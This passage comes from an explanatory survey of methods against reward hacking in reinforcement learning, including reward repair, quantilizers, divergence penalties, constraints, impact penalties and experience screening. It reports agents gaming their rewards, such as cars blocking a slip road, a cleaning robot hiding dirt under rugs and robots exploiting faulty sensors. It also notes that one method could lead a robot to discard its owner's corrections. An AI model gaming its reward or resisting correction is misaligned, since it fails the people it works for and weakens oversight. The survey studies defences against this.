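Here π is the behaviour that the written reward produces in those environments, and β measures how reliably the designer chooses well. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Since lava never appeared in the original environments, J<sub>true</sub>(π) is the same whether lava is harmless or disastrous. The written reward therefore leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

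A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still take risks. Suppose it assigns equal probability to rewards of −10, 0 and +10 per square of lava, and a short cut across two squares saves four steps, each with a reward of −1. The average reward for lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward gains 4 by taking the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot plan for bad cases instead. In the worst case, the short cut yields 4 − 20 = −16, so the robot goes around. In their simulated grid worlds, robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that took the reward literally.

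The drawback is that the robot avoids anything unfamiliar, including harmless things like a new rug. The method also works only if the robot recognises that something is new. If its vision system classifies lava as dirt, the robot won't be uncertain about the lava and will have no reason to avoid it.

More basically, inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well in the environments it was written for. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, count this among the restrictive assumptions of earlier work. The reward for the bicycle that rode in circles failed in its own training environment, so inverse reward design would treat the circling as evidence of what the designer wanted.

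Later versions of inverse reward design collect more evidence from the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer choose which of several reward functions would work best in the original environment, and selects the questions expected to most reduce uncertainty about the intended reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments where the current reward might fail and shows them to the designer before the robot is in use. It was tested in a simplified driving simulation. This method could alert the designer to lava, but only if the program can generate environments that contain it.

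### Correcting the reward with preferences

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, is meant for rewards that already fail. It keeps the written reward and learns a correction, g, which depends on the state, the action and the next state:

r<sub>repaired</sub>(s, a, s′) = r<sub>written</sub>(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

A program trains a policy on the current reward and pairs that policy's attempts with attempts by a base policy. A person picks the better attempt in each pair, the program fits g to these choices, and the cycle repeats. Comparing against a base policy helps because the exploit usually appears in only one of the two attempts.

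Suppose the trained policy's attempt scores 10 and the base policy's scores 8, but the person prefers the base policy's attempt because the trained policy broke a glass. The correction could add more than 2 to the base policy's score or subtract more than 2 from the trained policy's. Adding would also reward the base policy's mediocre movements. The method therefore favours subtracting, on the theory that most faulty rewards score something too highly. It also discourages correcting pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. Both tendencies weaken as the person makes more comparisons, so the method can eventually learn other corrections.

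The team tested the method in four simulators, three of which have continuous states with 50 to 312 dimensions. The first controls a group of cars on a motorway, with a written reward based on average speed, and the trained cars learn to block the slip road so that nobody can join. The second sets insulin doses for a diabetic patient, with a reward that overweights the cost of insulin. The third sets lockdown rules in a pandemic, and the fourth is a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. After two corrections, the repaired rewards produced substantially better policies than every competing method in all the simulators except the motorway, where they did as well as a reward learned from scratch. By the end, the method matched or beat every competitor, even when the base policy was an untrained network.

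Each result averages only three training runs. A program, rather than people, generated the preferences from the true reward, with some random errors. An attempt in the diabetes simulator lasts 5,760 steps, and a person comparing two attempts could easily overlook a difference in total reward that the program calculates exactly.

The repair was also incomplete. When the team trained on the repaired diabetes reward for longer than they had during the repair, performance eventually got worse. More comparisons might have revealed the remaining fault, but this method can't find faults that people don't perceive.

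### Choosing from the better part of ordinary behaviour

A different approach leaves errors in the reward but limits how strongly training can select for them. The **quantilizer**, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, ranks the behaviours a base policy might produce by their proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer can make any behaviour at most ten times as likely as it is under the base policy. In the earlier example, it would leave mugs on the edge of the shelf in at most 1% of attempts, and nobody would need to know where the proxy is wrong. But the limit also applies to success, so if the base policy shelves the mug in 5% of attempts, the quantilizer can do so in at most 50%.

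A quantilizer has to rank whole attempts. If a robot makes 100 movements and quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.1, an attempt can become up to 10<sup>100</sup> times as likely, so the guarantee is useless. The method also fails if the base policy is already dangerous. If the base policy breaks a glass in 5% of attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could break one in up to half of them.

### Staying near familiar states

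*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also relies on a base policy, but uses it to define a reasonable proxy. Almost no useful proxy meets Skalse and colleagues' standard, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation, r, across the states and actions that the base policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns.

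Average speed on a motorway meets this definition. When people drive normally, higher average speeds correlate with shorter journeys. The correlation breaks down when cars stop indefinitely on the slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do.

The remedy follows from a lower limit on the true reward. If each gain is the improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, then

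true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's visits to state-action pairs differ from the base policy's. Each pair has a ratio, which is how often the new policy visits it divided by how often the base policy does. χ² is the average of these ratios over the new policy's visits, minus 1.

Suppose the proxy reward has a correlation of r = 0.8 with the true reward under the base policy, and the trained policy raises the proxy reward by 1 standard deviation. If the χ² divergence between the states and actions the two policies visit is 1.25, the true reward rises by at least 0.41 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the trained policy may be worse than the base policy. Training therefore maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The program can't compute χ² directly in a large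 environment, so it trains a classifier to tell the two policies' visits apart and uses the output to estimate the ratios of their visit frequencies, which determine χ².

Developers of language models usually penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead of the χ² divergence. The KL divergence grows much more slowly as a policy moves towards states that the base policy rarely visits. If a policy spends all its time in a state that the base policy visits once in 1,000 steps, the KL divergence is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, while the χ² divergence is 999.

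### Why a penalty on actions isn't enough

The usual penalty for language models also compares the probabilities of individual actions, but over a long task, small changes in action can add up to a very different situation. In the diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions, while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range.

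The same thing can happen to a mug. Suppose the base policy slides it around a table in random movements with a standard deviation of 5 mm, and a new policy adds 1 mm towards the edge each time. For each movement, χ² is only about 0.04. After 100 movements, the mug is on average 10 cm closer to the edge, while the base policy's final positions have a standard deviation of 5 cm, so χ² for the final position is about 54. A policy that alternately added 1 mm towards the edge and 1 mm away from it would incur the same penalty on its actions but leave the mug where it would have been under the base policy. A penalty on visited states can distinguish the two policies.

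The table gives the median true reward from five training runs. Both kinds of penalty use χ². Higher rewards are better, and rewards for the motorway and diabetes simulators are in thousands.

| Simulator | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on visited states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
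| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the policy was far worse than the base policy in every simulator. Penalizing actions brought it back to roughly the base policy's level in the pandemic and diabetes simulators. Penalizing visits did better in all four simulators. It achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward for diabetes, but only about 11% for the pandemic.

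These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a developer who needs a proxy couldn't do.

How well the method works also depends on what the base policy already does. The robot in the drawer experiments sometimes opened the wrong drawer even before training on Robometer, and the training made this more common. In simulation, the change in its mix of successes, wrong-drawer failures and other failures corresponds to a χ² of only about 0.21. A penalty for departing from the base policy does little to prevent a mistake that policy already makes. It also discourages good behaviour that the base policy rarely shows.

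### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Many true rewards could have the same correlation with a given proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (not the *Pipette* team), train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They solve for that worst case and get

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

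In the example with r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1.25, the better formula raises the guaranteed gain from 0.41 to 0.50. When the policy moves further from the base policy, to χ² = 4, the guaranteed gain is still negative, at −0.24.

Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method trained its classifier too little, so its policies still visited some states that the base policy never did. Training the classifier more reduced those visits. Policies trained with both this change and the new objective had higher worst-case rewards than the earlier method's policies. The team then sampled 1,000 plausible true rewards for each of several correlations in the motorway and pandemic simulators. Under these samples, the new policies' rewards were generally higher on average and varied less.

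A version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. A designer can then use the worst-case weights to see which features the policy neglects. This version lost some of its advantage when the test included features missing from training.

The designer still has to choose the correlation r without seeing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each simulator and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for the motorway to 0.9 for diabetes. They acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee no longer holds.

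### Discounting uncertain rewards

Some reward errors might be detectable as uncertainty. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and collects several ratings of its reward. The score for an action is

score = μ / (1 + λ(ασ<sub>m</sub> + βσ<sub>h</sub>))

Here μ is the average estimated value, σ<sub>m</sub> measures disagreement among the networks, σ<sub>h</sub> measures disagreement among the raters, and λ, α and β set how much these disagreements lower the score. With λ = 5 and α = β = 0.5, an action with μ = 8, σ<sub>m</sub> = 0.5 and σ<sub>h</sub> = 3 scores 0.82. An action with μ = 5 and both disagreements at 0.2 scores 2.5, so the robot prefers it.

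The formula works as intended only when the estimated values are positive. If the two actions had values of −8 and −5, their scores would be −0.82 and −2.5, and the robot would choose the first, which is both worse and less certain. A designer could shift the rewards to keep every value positive, but the size of the shift would affect how much uncertainty influences the choice.

In a grid world with three traps that paid a misleading reward, the method cut visits to the traps from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 attempts. This is weak evidence that it would work with people, because all the raters were simulated and Singha designed one of them to rate the traps erratically, so the raters disagreed at exactly the places the agent should avoid. In a simulated walking task, the method's policies scored about 110, while competing policies scored about 350. Singha treats 110 as the score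 for proper walking and the higher scores as signs of exploitation, but a high score alone can't show that a policy is exploiting the reward.

The method assumes that larger errors come with more disagreement, so it fails when a mistake is shared. For example, the people who judged the simulated hand in front of the camera could all have agreed that it was grasping the object.

### Setting limits on harm

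A constraint limits harm instead of weighing it against reward, so the designer doesn't have to guess how many shelved mugs would make up for a broken glass. The designer defines a measure of harm, such as the number of broken glasses, and asks for the policy with the highest reward whose expected harm is at most d. One common method multiplies the harm by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises the weight while the harm is above d and lowers it when the harm is below d.

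Unlike several of the methods above, constraints have a fairly long record in continuous control. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) trained simulated walking robots to earn reward while staying mostly inside a safe area. But a limit on expected cost still allows some violations. With d = 0.01, a robot may break a glass on one trip in 100, and a robot that learns the cost by trial and error has to break some glasses first. Constraints can also conflict, a problem that rulebooks address.

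Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints only move the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) shows how well constraints can work when they are easy to write. A robot in a five-by-five grid has to take four pieces of dirt to a bin, and a sensor rewards it for every square that doesn't look dirty. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot covered dirt with rugs and delivered none. Osei then added a penalty for covering dirt or finishing with dirt in hand, and the robot delivered two pieces but finished still holding a third. The second robot also trained for longer and learned partly from demonstrations of proper cleaning, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

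In this grid, the sensor's total gain equals the pieces delivered plus the pieces covered or kept. So if at most K pieces can be covered or kept, deliveries fall short of the sensor's gain by at most K. The equation is exact because Osei built the world and could list every way to fool the sensor. In a real kitchen, a designer could miss some, such as a robot pushing the dirt under the fridge.

### Penalising side effects that nobody listed

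Impact penalties are meant to discourage damage without a list of what might be damaged. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises a robot for making other states harder to reach than they would be in some baseline. Moving a glass incurs little penalty because the robot can move it back, but breaking it incurs a larger one because every state with that glass intact becomes unreachable.

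The penalty can be out of proportion to the harm, though. Suppose a kitchen has 20 glasses, each either intact or broken, and the penalty gives every combination equal weight. Breaking one glass rules out half of the combinations, so the penalty is 0.5. The second broken glass adds only 0.25 and the third 0.125, although the owner probably minds each about equally.

**Attainable utility preservation**, from Turner and colleagues, measures the robot's ability to pursue other goals instead:

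penalty = average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ is the most reward the robot could still collect if it switched to auxiliary goal i after the action. The auxiliary goals don't have to reflect what the owner cares about, and even randomly generated ones worked in small grid worlds. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it also penalises actions that greatly increase the robot's ability to pursue other goals.

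The best-known experiments with both penalties used grid worlds, as did a 2020 test of attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a much larger game. These results don't show that either penalty would work on a robot arm. Relative reachability looks particularly hard to transfer, because even a coarse division of six dimensions gives 64 million cells whose reachability the program would have to estimate. Attainable utility preservation needs only a value function for each auxiliary goal, which a neural network can learn from continuous observations.

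Both penalties also depend heavily on the baseline:

- If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. A kitchen robot might stop someone from eating breakfast.
- If the baseline is the world as it would be had the robot never acted, the robot may undo its own good work. After earning a reward for catching a falling vase, it could reduce its penalty by letting the vase fall again.
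- If each action is compared with doing nothing for one step, the robot has no reason to undo anything. But the program must then predict how both cases would continue, or it will miss delayed damage, such as a mug that slides slowly off a tilted tray.

On a physical robot, someone also has to define "doing nothing". An arm that cuts power to its motors may drop the mug it is holding, so staying still is a better default. For a car on a motorway, neither cutting the power nor freezing the controls is safe.

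Even with a good baseline, the penalty treats irreversibility as a sign of harm, so it discourages a robot from cracking an egg for an omelette but does little to stop it from rearranging all the papers on someone's desk.

### Rejecting experience that would change the goal

A reward can match the goal through early training and then go wrong when the robot discovers a faulty sensor. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, screen each new piece of experience before the robot learns from it. The method starts with some experience that contains no exploits, and uses it to train a reward model and a value function. When a new reward differs noticeably from the model's prediction, the program takes these steps:

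1. It makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. It runs both resulting policies from the same starting states.
3. It scores both with the current reward model and value function, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. It keeps the new experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well. Otherwise it discards the experience and resets the environment.

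Training the copies for many steps matters because a single update barely changes the policy. By the time small updates have visibly changed the behaviour, the value function already assigns the new behaviour a higher value.

The experiments used three simulated bodies with continuous states and actions, two of which had sensor faults. The first, a four-legged robot, normally earned reward mainly for moving forward. Its fault was modelled on an accelerometer that hard footfalls overload. Whenever the contact force exceeded 400 and the forward speed exceeded 3.5, the fault added ten times the contact force to the reward, so each faulty reading added more than 4,000. A cheetah-like robot received a similar bonus for running fast with its front end close to the ground, where an optical speed sensor would overestimate its speed. The third body was an arm that could earn a reward of 50 by holding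 its tip over a hidden spot. Random movements almost never triggered any of these bonuses, so data from those movements could serve as the clean starting data.

Policies from ordinary training exploited the bonuses. With screening, policies performed about as well as those trained on the true reward, averaged over ten runs per task. The same was true in four grid worlds. Policies that stopped learning after the clean data did much worse on the continuous tasks, so screening preserved most of the benefit of further training.

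A simpler method did nearly as well. It froze the reward model after training on the clean data and let the policy keep learning from that model's rewards, with no screening. This matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks, including all three continuous ones. The sensor-fault experiments therefore show that a reward model trained before the fault appears can prevent the exploit, but they give little evidence that screening is needed. The clearest evidence for screening comes from a grid world where the frozen model contained errors and performance collapsed without screening. One run with the four-legged robot suggests the same danger, since the policy exploited errors in the frozen model and its real performance collapsed while its predicted reward rose far above anything achievable.

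Opryshko and colleagues prove that if each copy's score is within ε of its true return, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and keeps any that would raise it by more than 2ε, but nothing guarantees that ε is small.

Screening gives the policy more freedom to improve than a penalty for leaving a base policy's usual states does. The team tested in four grid worlds whether any penalty strength would favour a policy trained on the true reward over both the safe starting policy and the exploiting one. In one world, no strength did so in any of ten runs. In the other three, the result varied with the type of penalty and how the policies chose their actions.

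Screening made training on the continuous tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. It would be harder to use on a physical robot, because in step 2 the copy that had learned the exploit would carry it out in the real world. A learned simulator could replace those trials, but the team tested one only in a simple grid world.

The method can't detect an error that was present from the start. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat in a racing game that learns to collect bonuses repeatedly instead of finishing the course. If the clean data include the bonuses, the reward model rewards them too, and the screen doesn't reject the exploit. Because the screen relies on the old reward model, it could also make a robot reject its owner's corrections. If the owner later adds a penalty for broken glasses, the copy that learns from the penalty may take longer routes, which the old reward model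 scores as worse. The program would then discard the correction as if it came from a faulty sensor.
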